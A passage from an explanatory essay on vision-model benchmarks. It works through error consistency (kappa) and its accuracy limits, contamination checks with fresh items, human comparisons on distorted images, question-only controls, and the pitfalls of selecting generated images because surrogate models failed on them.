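This experiment also helps separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, training raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the evidence was still in the image and the model had mostly lacked experience with it. At the strongest level of Mosaic, accuracy rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so much of the remaining error probably comes from lost information. The trained model may rely on cues that no person would use, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so high accuracy after training shows that the images contain enough signal to identify the category, not that the object is visible to people.

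The human comparison took place in a darkened laboratory. Nineteen students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a small bonus for high accuracy. Each student classified 600 images, 300 for each of two distortions, which makes 11,400 trials in total and about six people per distortion. The table compares them with EVA-02, one of the two best models overall:

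| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% |

EVA-02 beat the average person on every distortion and the best person on four. GPT-4o, at 54.1%, also beat the average person overall. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on distorted images. Li and colleagues call the reversal a paradigm shift.

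The reversal is real, but not all of it is evidence of better object recognition. The largest leads are on Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes. Li and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with covered objects because some learned by filling in hidden patches of images. If so, EVA-02 was already used to working from partial images, even though the shapes were new to it. At the strongest levels, the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object, but models can still use any background that remains visible. Blue water, for example, makes a boat or a fish more likely than a chair.

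LAION-C ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both and the rest switched order.

### What "out-of-distribution" can mean when the training data are unknown

LAION is public, so Li and colleagues could compare their benchmark with it directly. They couldn't do that for GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. For such a model, "out-of-distribution" can only mean that the images differ from a public collection that probably resembles the training data. The images are therefore only likely to be unfamiliar to the model, and the benchmark's designer should name the collection used for comparison.

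New combinations offer a stronger argument that test images are unfamiliar, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any dataset. With 1,000 objects, 20 colours, 20 materials and 50 settings, there are 20 million combinations, and adding a factor with ten values makes 200 million. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur together in LAION-400M's captions, and that even plausible ones such as "melted apple" are rare or missing. Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, so some of these pairs may still appear in the images. Even so, a designer who combines several ordinary factors can be fairly confident that most of the results are new without seeing the training data.

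A benchmark designer can also train the models. For the small models that Han and colleagues trained, "beyond the trained range" has an exact meaning, at least for the final stage of training.

Dates also help, because a model can't have trained on a distortion invented after its training ended, unless something similar already existed. This doesn't protect against familiarity in models trained after the benchmark is published. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images are freely available and could end up in a web-scale training set by accident. Their experiment shows how much that could raise a score. If a new model scored 90% on Vertical Lines, the designer would need to test it on a seventh, unpublished distortion before concluding that it generalises.

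### What freshly generated items protect against

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. A program that generates a benchmark's items can replace them at any time, and comparing the model's scores on old and new items gives an estimate of how much contamination raised its score.

If a model has memorised a share m of the public items and solves the rest with its ordinary accuracy s, it scores m + (1 − m)s on the public items and s on fresh items of the same difficulty. Scores of 80% on public items and 60% on fresh ones would then give m = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, meaning that the model has memorised about half of the public items.

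A large training set doesn't prevent memorisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a program that learned to find its way through generated mazes, seeing only the cells around it. Even after training on 20,000 mazes, it did much better on those than on new ones.

Fresh test items prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it may still have trained on similar items from the same generator. Before any training on VisRO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 12.0% of the ordinary puzzles in a group of six tasks. After standard training on 600,000 generated examples, it solved 49.9%. All the test puzzles were new, so the 38-point gain didn't come from recalling particular answers. On the separate split, with harder puzzles or different rules, the gain was only 15 points, from 9.1% to 23.9%.

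The model had learned a real skill, but a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests. To detect this, the designer has to keep part of the generator, as well as individual items, out of training. Han and colleagues do this in their icon-counting task, where even the ordinary test uses kinds of icon that never appear in training. But they have published their generators, so other developers can train on similar puzzles. Later tests will therefore need unreleased rules.

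Another check is whether training on the generator improves performance on other tasks. When Han and colleagues tripled the training of a simpler version of their model, which runs the vision encoder only once, its average score on the two VisRO tests rose from 45.1% to 49.9%. But its scores fell on all four general tests of questions about images, including a drop from 75.4% to 71.6% on MMBench.

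## What do a model's mistakes show that its accuracy does not?

Two classifiers that each name 80 of 100 photographs correctly get the same score, even if they miss entirely different photographs. Fresh test items and separate splits don't change this, because accuracy counts mistakes and records nothing else about them. Researchers can recover some of the missing information with four questions:

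- Which images does the model get wrong, and do people get the same ones wrong?
- Which wrong answer does it give?
- Do its failures follow difficulty, so that a model that fails on an easy picture also fails on a harder one?
- Does it fail every time it sees the image, or only on some runs?

### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed error consistency, the standard measure of how far two observers fail on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. When both observers are right most of the time, the images they both get right reveal little about how either works, so the few errors are the most informative trials.

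The calculation uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Let p_obs be the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on a share ab and both wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b), so the agreement expected by chance is

p_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two judges:

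κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Kappa is 1 if the two always fail together and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. It is negative if they tend to fail on different images.

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right and agree on 80 of them:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 70 | 10 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 10 |

By chance, the two observers would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of the images, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They are both wrong on ten images, compared with about four if their errors were unrelated.

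*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a hypothetical model that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the model and the person have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied, which is 37.5% in the example.

### How accuracy limits agreement

Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. On 100 images, a model that is 95% accurate makes five errors and a person who is 80% accurate makes 20. Even if all five of the model's errors are among the person's 20, the two disagree on 15 images, so agreement can't exceed 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, so kappa can't exceed (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. In the copying picture, this is a model that copies a quarter of the person's results and gets everything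 else right. A perfect model has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes, since it has no errors to share.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images on which people are right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of people's results that the model copies, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but the model's accuracy still limits how high it can be. A model that is 95% accurate on such images can copy at most 10% of the results, because half of what it copies is wrong.

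The limit on kappa matters for LAION-C, the benchmark of unusual distortions. Li and colleagues found kappas between people and models from 0 to 0.4, about the same range as an earlier study had found for older models and other images. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that the best ones use different strategies from people. For some distortions, the kappa can't support that conclusion. On Luminance Checkerboard, EVA-02 scored 93.6% and the average person 53.1%. Two observers with those accuracies can't have a kappa above about 0.14, so a low value would follow from the two accuracies alone. On Mosaic the scores were 53.6% and 50.8%, so the limit is about 0.94 and a low kappa would be informative.

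### How noisy the measure is

When accuracy is high, errors are few, so a single image can change kappa a lot. Suppose two observers each misclassify two of 100 images. Their kappa is −0.02 if they share neither error, 0.49 if they share one and 1 if they share both.

Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in kappa by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new set of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021.

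They then reanalysed the 2021 data, in which 52 models and several people classified distorted photographs. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the models, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Rankings from the resampled data had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the original ranking, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. (The paper puts this at 88%, but tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.) Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, uses the same human data. A CLIP model ranked first on it, and any of the top ten could have been second.

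They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. Few experiments with people collect that many trials per observer.

### Which wrong answer

Error consistency counts a dog mistaken for a cat and a dog mistaken for a lorry as the same error. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) uses an exam analogy to explain what this leaves out. Two students who miss the same question may both have found it hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they probably reason in similar ways.

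The measure it proposes, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers get wrong. Let p̃_obs be the share of those images on which they give the same wrong answer, and p̃_exp the share expected if each gave its wrong answers equally often but independently of the other. Then

MA = (p̃_obs − p̃_exp) / (1 − p̃_exp).

For example, suppose a person and a model both misclassify the same ten pictures of dogs, and each answers "cat" five times and "bear" five times. Their chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If they give the same answer on eight of the ten pictures, their misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

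Misclassification agreement can be measured only on images that both observers got wrong, and accurate observers have few of these in common. Class-level error divergence avoids this problem by comparing modified confusion matrices, which are tables of the answers an observer gives for each true category. The two observers therefore don't need to have seen the same images. A larger divergence means that their confusions are less alike.

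Xu and colleagues, who built the difficulty scale based on human accuracy, used this divergence to compare people's mistakes under different distortions. People's confusions were about 0.60 standard deviations more similar between two conditions in the same difficulty regime than between two in different regimes. Sharing a distortion type made a difference of only 0.16. Difficulty therefore seems to affect people's confusions more than the type of distortion does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity among the milder conditions may be due to chance, because people made few errors there.

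### Human-like errors at different levels of difficulty

In the near regime, where distortions are moderate, people largely failed on the same images and tended to give the same wrong answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion gives some pictures a "false lead", a specific wrong category that several viewers choose. In the far regime, where people do much worse, error consistency between them declined gradually and misclassification agreement fell faster. This was clearest for low-contrast images, where people agreed strongly about which images were unrecognisable but hardly at all about what those images showed.

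To compare models, they averaged the two measures for each model and divided by the value for pairs of people. The ranking of architectures changed with difficulty:

| Regime | Most human-like errors | Least human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Caption-trained encoders such as CLIP, and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far | Caption-trained encoders, and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

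For heavily blurred or noisy images, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. No family of models matched people's errors nearly as closely as people matched each other's. One sentence in the paper's introduction swaps transformers and convolutional networks, but the abstract and results agree with the table.

Averaging over all strengths of distortion would have hidden this change. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks look human-like under mild distortion because texture and shape still indicate the same answer, and that transformers hold up under strong distortion because they depend less on fine texture. Accuracy may also explain part of the change. Transformers were often more accurate than the other models on lightly distorted images, and convolutional networks became much less accurate on strongly distorted ones. A gap in accuracy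 in either direction limits kappa, so the family whose accuracy is closest to people's has an advantage. Xu and colleagues also leave open how much of the difference between families comes from training rather than architecture.

### Silhouettes and 45 models

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) compared 45 models with people on tasks based on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group parts into wholes. One task used 80 black silhouettes from 16 categories, which ten people had classified in an earlier experiment on texture and shape. People averaged 71.9% accuracy, and 34 of the models did better. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. This human-human ceiling is the reference for how closely a model can be expected to match a person.

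Four models reached it, all of them commercial chatbots:

| | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 76.2% | 0.218 |

GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16 have the same accuracy, but GPT-5.5's kappa is more than twice as high. Athreya and Malladi show what drives the difference by rewriting kappa as

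κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − p_exp),

where m is 1 for an image that the model gets right and 0 otherwise, p is the share of the ten people who got it right, and Cov is the covariance. Kappa is therefore high when the model fails on the silhouettes that most people also fail on. They add that accuracy leaves kappa free to vary, which overstates the case given the limits above, but the two models with equal accuracy show how much room there is.

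They also counted how often each model gave people's most common answer, right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 gave that answer on 81.2% of the silhouettes, more often than it named the correct category. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 71.3%, well below its accuracy. When Opus 4.6 was wrong, it often made the same mistake as a typical person.

The ranking is uncertain because it rests on only 80 silhouettes. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human-human ceiling, so its lead over the average pair of people could be noise. Kappa for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The next two versions of Opus scored 0.329 and 0.389. Their training may have made their errors less human-like, but a few images could also explain much of the difference. A high kappa on silhouettes also does not reliably predict human-like answers on other tasks, since the correlations between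 the models' rankings on the study's four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

### What a blur shows about mechanism

Human-like errors may suggest that a model recognises objects as people do, but they do not prove it. In 2023, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos suggested this about Imagen, an image generator that they had turned into a classifier. Its errors matched people's with a kappa of 0.31, the highest then known, and it had a shape bias of 99% on the texture–shape conflict images. They speculated that the cause was either the noise in its training or its generative objective, which taught it to produce images and not just classify them. The idea bears on an old debate about whether the brain recognises things by comparing what the eye receives with its own predictions.

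Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. In February 2026, Wolff, Klein and colleagues, in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whether this step was enough to explain the result. They took a large CLIP model, left its weights alone, and blurred or shrank the test images:

| | Kappa with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
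|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring the images closed more than half of the gap between the CLIP model and people, and improved most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested. They attribute the improvement to how briefly the volunteers saw each image. In a fifth of a second, the eye and the first stages of the visual system pass on mainly coarse detail. When the researchers filtered the images according to published measurements of human sensitivity to detail, kappa rose to 0.365, almost as much as with the best blur.

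Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy to exactly the human level, which makes a high kappa easier to reach, but this is probably not the main reason kappa rose. If we treat the model as copying some of people's results, the average scores correspond to copying about 26% of them before the blur and 37% after it. This estimate is rough because the published kappas are averages over many kinds of distortion.

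The same weights gave a kappa of 0.28 or 0.37 depending on how sharp the images were. A difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that they work differently, unless both received images with the same amount of detail. The result removes the main support for the claim that Imagen's generative training made its errors human-like, though the training objective may still have an effect.

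Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of one network on the same data, changing only the training objective. One version learned only to predict an image's category, another learned only which images are likely, and the rest combined the two objectives in different proportions. On each of six comparisons with people, including error consistency and shape bias, the best version was one that combined the two objectives.

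A mixture could have been best in all six comparisons by chance. If the proportions made no difference, one of the nine mixtures would be the best of the 11 versions 82% of the time, and this would happen in all six comparisons about 30% of the time. The better evidence that the proportions matter is that the best versions often lay close to an equal mixture.

### Do failures follow difficulty?

In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested whether image classifiers get easy pictures wrong but harder ones right. A pupil who gets 2 × 3 wrong and 2 × 3 × 4 right has probably memorised the second answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to write descriptions and DALL-E 3 to draw 36,000 pictures, covering 100 ImageNet categories and ten attributes such as occlusion, lighting and size. Each combination of category and attribute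 has 12 easy, 12 medium and 12 hard pictures. An easy golden retriever might be fully visible, and a hard one might be buried in leaves with its snout and one eye showing. Ten volunteers compared 900 of the pictures in pairs, and their judgements closely matched the intended levels (rank correlation 0.88).

The pictures form 12,000 triplets, each with one easy, one medium and one hard picture. A model's answers to a triplet can be right or wrong in eight combinations, four of which follow the expected order: all three right, only the hard one wrong, only the easy one right, and all three wrong. The order score is the share of triplets with one of these four patterns. The 12 classifiers in the study scored between about 84% and 91%. Huang and colleagues conclude that models develop a human-like sense of difficulty without being taught it.

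A score of 85% sounds high, but independent answers would also follow the order most of the time. Suppose that a model has accuracies e, m and h on easy, medium and hard pictures, and that its answers within a triplet are otherwise unrelated. It follows the order if it gets the easy and medium pictures right, whatever happens on the hard one, or if it gets the medium and hard pictures wrong, whatever happens on the easy one. The expected order score is therefore

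em + (1 − m)(1 − h).

With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 40%, this is 0.63 + 0.18 = 81%. The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Huang and colleagues report for six of their models:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Order score if answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 73% | 50% | 20% | 77% |
| ResNet-101 | 77% | 50% | 19% | 79% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83% | 62% | 27% | 79% |
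| ConvNeXt-B | 88% | 81% | 39% | 83% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 89% | 76% | 30% | 85% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90% | 83% | 36% | 85% |

ResNet-101's order score is at least five points above its chance value, so its failures follow difficulty beyond the general decline in accuracy. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the chance value is higher than the lowest score in the study. Most of the order score therefore reflects lower average accuracy on harder pictures. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate models have higher order scores, with a correlation of 0.77, and suggest that accurate models may learn in a more human-like way. The formula may also explain this result, because the chance value in the table rises with accuracy too. Subtracting the chance value, as kappa does, would give a more useful score.

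A triplet may also break the order because its images are faulty. DALL-E sometimes generated the wrong breed of dog, or placed the object meant to hide the target near it without covering it. Huang and colleagues removed some of these images by hand.

Experiments suggest that people can tell apart roughly 6 to 12 colours of dots in a chart. Athreya and Malladi also tested whether models' accuracy starts to drop at around that number, as it should if models group colours the way people do. No family of models showed a drop there, though the test has only 40 images.

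### Testing with a quarter of the images

If the difficulty of pictures is predictable, a test can skip those that would reveal little about a given model. Huang and colleagues built such an adaptive test, modelled on the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. For each combination of category and attribute, the test first gives the model one easy picture worth one point, two medium pictures worth two points each and one hard picture worth four. The score out of nine determines the five pictures in the second round. A model with seven points, for example, gets two medium and three hard ones. The full test uses nine of every 36 pictures, or 9,000 in total.

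The adaptive test showed ResNet-18, the weakest model tested, an average of 3.5 easy and 1.6 hard pictures per combination, and showed ConvNeXt-B 1.6 easy and 4.0 hard ones. For six models, it estimated overall accuracy to within 0.6 points of the accuracy on all 36,000 pictures. Its estimates for the separate attributes were also closer to the full-set values than estimates from 9,000 pictures chosen at random, three per level.

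The test works as long as accuracy falls from one level to the next, whether or not the strong claim about human-like learning is true. But different models see different pictures, so researchers can't calculate error consistency between them, or between a model and a person who took the full test.

### Does the same failure come back?

A chatbot's answer can vary from run to run, so a single wrong answer may be a stable failure or bad luck. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published in November 2026, separates the two by having each model answer every question six times. It contains 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and 316 of the questions include an image. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change surface details.

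If a model is right on c of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is 1 for six right answers, 5/15 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the values for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth on five attempts out of six, its accuracy on the family is 96%, but its score for all 16 answers is only 33%.

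| | One attempt right | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 21.3% |

These figures fall steeply, but less steeply than they would if the errors were random. If every answer from Claude Opus 5.5 had an independent 91.2% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 23% of the time. The actual figure is 63.0% because its errors cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

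The stable failures depend more on the details of the question than on the general skill. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, but different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total. Such a result is a reason to study that image before concluding that the models lack spatial reasoning.

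Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the 5,552 wrong answers. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Gemini 4 Carbon independently classified the same failures and attributed 72% to visual perception. About 16% of the failed items involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. Longer reasoning did little to reduce perception errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its score for all 16 answers by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by three points on vision questions.

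Different questions were also hard for people and for models. Across 19 question types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. The selection of questions exaggerates this contrast, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of a panel of models had failed.

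The benchmark can't show whether people are more reliable than models, because the four people tested answered each original question only once and answered none of the variants. They were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the leading models, even though the researchers had removed every question that more than one of them got wrong. A person who made random errors at that rate would get all 16 answers right about 21% of the time.

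Run-to-run variation also affects error consistency. If a model fails on different images each time it is tested, its errors can't closely match people's on any single run. Kappa between two runs of the same model would measure how consistent its errors are, much as the human-human ceiling measures agreement between people.

### Should a model make human-like errors?

The case for human-like errors is strongest when a model stands in for people. Developers already use vision models to screen chart designs and describe images for people who can't see them. Athreya and Malladi point out that a model which groups coloured marks differently from its human audience can give bad advice in such tasks, however accurate it is. Networks that scientists use as models of human vision should also reproduce people's failures, not just their successes. Xu and colleagues add that human-like errors make a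 system easier to predict and to trust. Human accuracy declines gradually as images get worse, while models do very well on some distortions and very badly on others.

For most other uses, such as reading hospital scans, a right answer is better than a human-like mistake. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a model could reach a kappa of 0.674 with people on their benchmark, but only with an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible kappa approaches zero. They argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy is bound to use features that people don't.

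Human-like errors can even be harmful when a person checks the model's work. Suppose again that a person and a model are each right on 80 of 100 images, and that someone re-examines every image on which only one of them is right. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on four images. With a kappa of 0.375, both are wrong on ten, so the check misses two and a half times as many mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues raised the same concern in 2025 about language models that supervise other language models.

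The images a model is used on always differ somewhat from a benchmark's, so accuracy alone doesn't show which new images the model will get wrong. The pattern of its errors helps to predict this, which is useful even to someone who doesn't care whether people would fail on the same images. If a model misses objects mainly when a fine mesh covers them, its owner knows not to use it with cameras behind wire fences.

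## When is a low score not a failure of vision?

Benchmarks record some errors that have little to do with vision. The image may not contain the object that its label names, or the hard part of the question may be arithmetic. If the wording of a question gives away the answer, a model can get it right without using the image, and a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacks some knowledge.

### Questions that need no image

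A question-only control finds questions that can be answered without the image. The tester reruns the benchmark with the images removed and compares the result with the ordinary score and the score expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 got 2 of ActiveVision's 85 items right without the images, so the benchmark passes easily.

Some widely used benchmarks do worse. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the control for seven vision-language models with downloadable weights. Two of the three benchmarks, POPE and MME, consist of yes-or-no questions. Those in POPE are about whether a named object is in the picture. The third, A-OKVQA, has four-option questions that draw on general knowledge. Some of the models don't accept a question without an image, so the researchers supplied a plain black picture.

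They also damaged the images in two ways. In one, black covered the top half and the bottom-left quarter of the picture. In the other, they mixed one part picture with three parts random noise. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B:

| | Guessing | No image | Three quarters black | Three quarters noise | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 50% | 50% | 81% | 60% | 96% |
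| MME | 50% | 54% | 81% | 81% | 92% |
| A-OKVQA | 25% | 51% | 72% | 73% | 90% |

Without an image, the seven models scored near chance on POPE and MME, but they scored between 38% and 51% on A-OKVQA, where guessing would give 25%. Lan and colleagues' conclusion that all the models fall to near chance therefore does not hold for A-OKVQA. On that benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 51% without the image and 90% with it, so it can earn about 40% of its above-chance score from the text alone ((0.51 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.4).

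Reporting the question-only score beside the ordinary one fixes this. Deleting every question that a model answers correctly without the image is riskier, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A single run would therefore also remove about a quarter of the questions that do need the image. Running several models, or the same model with the options reordered, helps distinguish lucky guesses from questions that can be answered without the image.

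The results with damaged images are harder to interpret. All seven models still scored 76% to 81% on POPE with three quarters of the picture black, and Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy is insensitive to the loss of visual evidence. But the right answer to 151 of their 300 POPE questions is "no", and blacking out part of a picture doesn't change that. A model that answered "no" whenever it didn't detect the object would get all of those right. To reach 78% overall, it would need to detect the object for only 56% of the remaining questions, which seems possible because large objects often extend into the visible quarter.

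Their experiments on single objects are more telling. They took POPE pictures that contain the named object and blacked out only its pixels. The models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time, but a bicycle-shaped black patch is still good evidence of a bicycle. In 117 pictures, they used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer became "no". Qwen3-VL-4B still answered "yes" for 27% of these pictures and LLaVA-1.5-7B for 63%. The models had probably inferred the object from the rest of the scene, as a person might expect a glove on a baseball field. This inference raises scores on ordinary photographs, where the expected object is usually present.

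### Images chosen because a model failed on them

To get hard images, benchmark designers often generate a large pool, run a surrogate model on it, and keep the images the model gets wrong.

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to combine objects from 113 ImageNet categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The combinations were unusual, such as a backpack in a wheat field. The initial pool was easy for a large CLIP model, which recognised 94% to 96% of the pictures, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. *ImageNet-D* then kept only the pictures that four surrogate models, three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50, all got wrong. After people checked the labels, 4,835 pictures were left.

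| | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16, a vision transformer | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4, choosing between two categories | 88.8% | 72.0% |

None of these four models was a surrogate, so the failures transferred to models that weren't used to choose the pictures. The large CLIP model scores zero by construction, although it recognised about 95% of the pool. A low score on ImageNet-D therefore means that a model tends to fail on the same pictures as the surrogates, not that it usually fails on strange backgrounds. The score on the unselected pool should appear next to the ImageNet-D score. MiniGPT-4's 72% looks better than the others partly because it had only two options to choose from, so guessing would have given 50%.

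Selecting the pictures that surrogate models get wrong also concentrates faulty pictures. Suppose that a generator draws 10,000 pictures and leaves the named object out of 200. A surrogate will be marked wrong on nearly all of those 200. If it also fails on 4% of the 9,800 sound pictures, that adds 392 errors. If the other three surrogates all fail on only half of those 392, the final set has 196 sound pictures and about 200 faulty ones. About half of the test is then faulty, compared with 2% of the original pool.

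This is why the human check matters. Zhang and colleagues had graduate students review the pictures, then recruited 679 online workers, whose answers agreed 91% of the time. The check was fairly lenient because it also accepted objects that people could use as the named one.

Sivakumar and colleagues automated the process in November 2026 and left people out of the selection. They call their target the "Goldilocks Zone", between tiny pixel changes and a whole new dataset. The search starts from a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes ten edits, each of which adds another thing to the scene, changes how the object looks or changes the setting. A filter then discards captions that read badly, using their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

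perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where n is the number of words (or word pieces) and pᵢ is the probability that the language model gave to word i after seeing the ones before it. The cut-off is 80, which corresponds to choosing among 80 equally likely words at every step. An image generator draws a picture for each surviving caption, and an object detector rejects any picture in which it can't find the labelled object. Of the rest, the picture with the highest error (loss) on the surrogate decides which edit to keep. The search then adds another edit to that caption, to a depth of three. By the third round, the dragonfly sits on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, with tiny planets orbiting it. A caption can evidently read fluently and still describe an implausible scene.

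Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and by about 23% on questions about images. On ImageNet categories, four classifiers averaged 74% to 77% at the first depth, about 49% at the second, and 24% to 32% at the third. Accuracy hardly changed on pictures generated with the unedited caption, so the artificial look of the pictures did not cause the drop. The choice of surrogate didn't matter much either, since six surrogates of very different designs led to similar drops in other models.

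Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the models share weaknesses. Transfer is good evidence that the failures are not specific to one surrogate, but it can't distinguish a shared weakness from a bad picture, because every model will fail to name a dragonfly that is missing from the picture.

The researchers ran one small human check of the detector. Seven people looked at 699 pictures that the researchers had generated without using the detector, so that its verdicts could be compared with people's. The detector and the people agreed on 521 pictures. The detector rejected 99 that did show the object and passed 79 that didn't. The paper reports a figure of 84% for the detector, calling it recall in one place and precision in another. Only precision fits the counts, because a recall of 84% would mean that the detector and the people agreed the object was missing in only one picture. So about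 16% of the pictures that the detector passes do not show the labelled object, compared with about 1% in the final check of CNS-Bench's filter.

The search may make this worse. At the first depth, about five pictures per source image passed the detector. If 16% of them are faulty, more than half of the source images would have at least one faulty picture, and that picture is likely to have the highest loss. The search would then build the next round on a caption that made the generator drop the object.

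Some of the other "errors" may be correct descriptions. Adding a hot-air balloon was the edit that all six surrogates most often agreed was hardest, and adding a telephone booth was also among the top five. ImageNet has categories for balloons and pay phones, so a classifier that answers "balloon" may have correctly named the added object. Adding a second object also lowered accuracy more than the other kinds of edit did. Accepting any label that fits the picture, as Volkov and colleagues do for ImageNet, would remove this problem.

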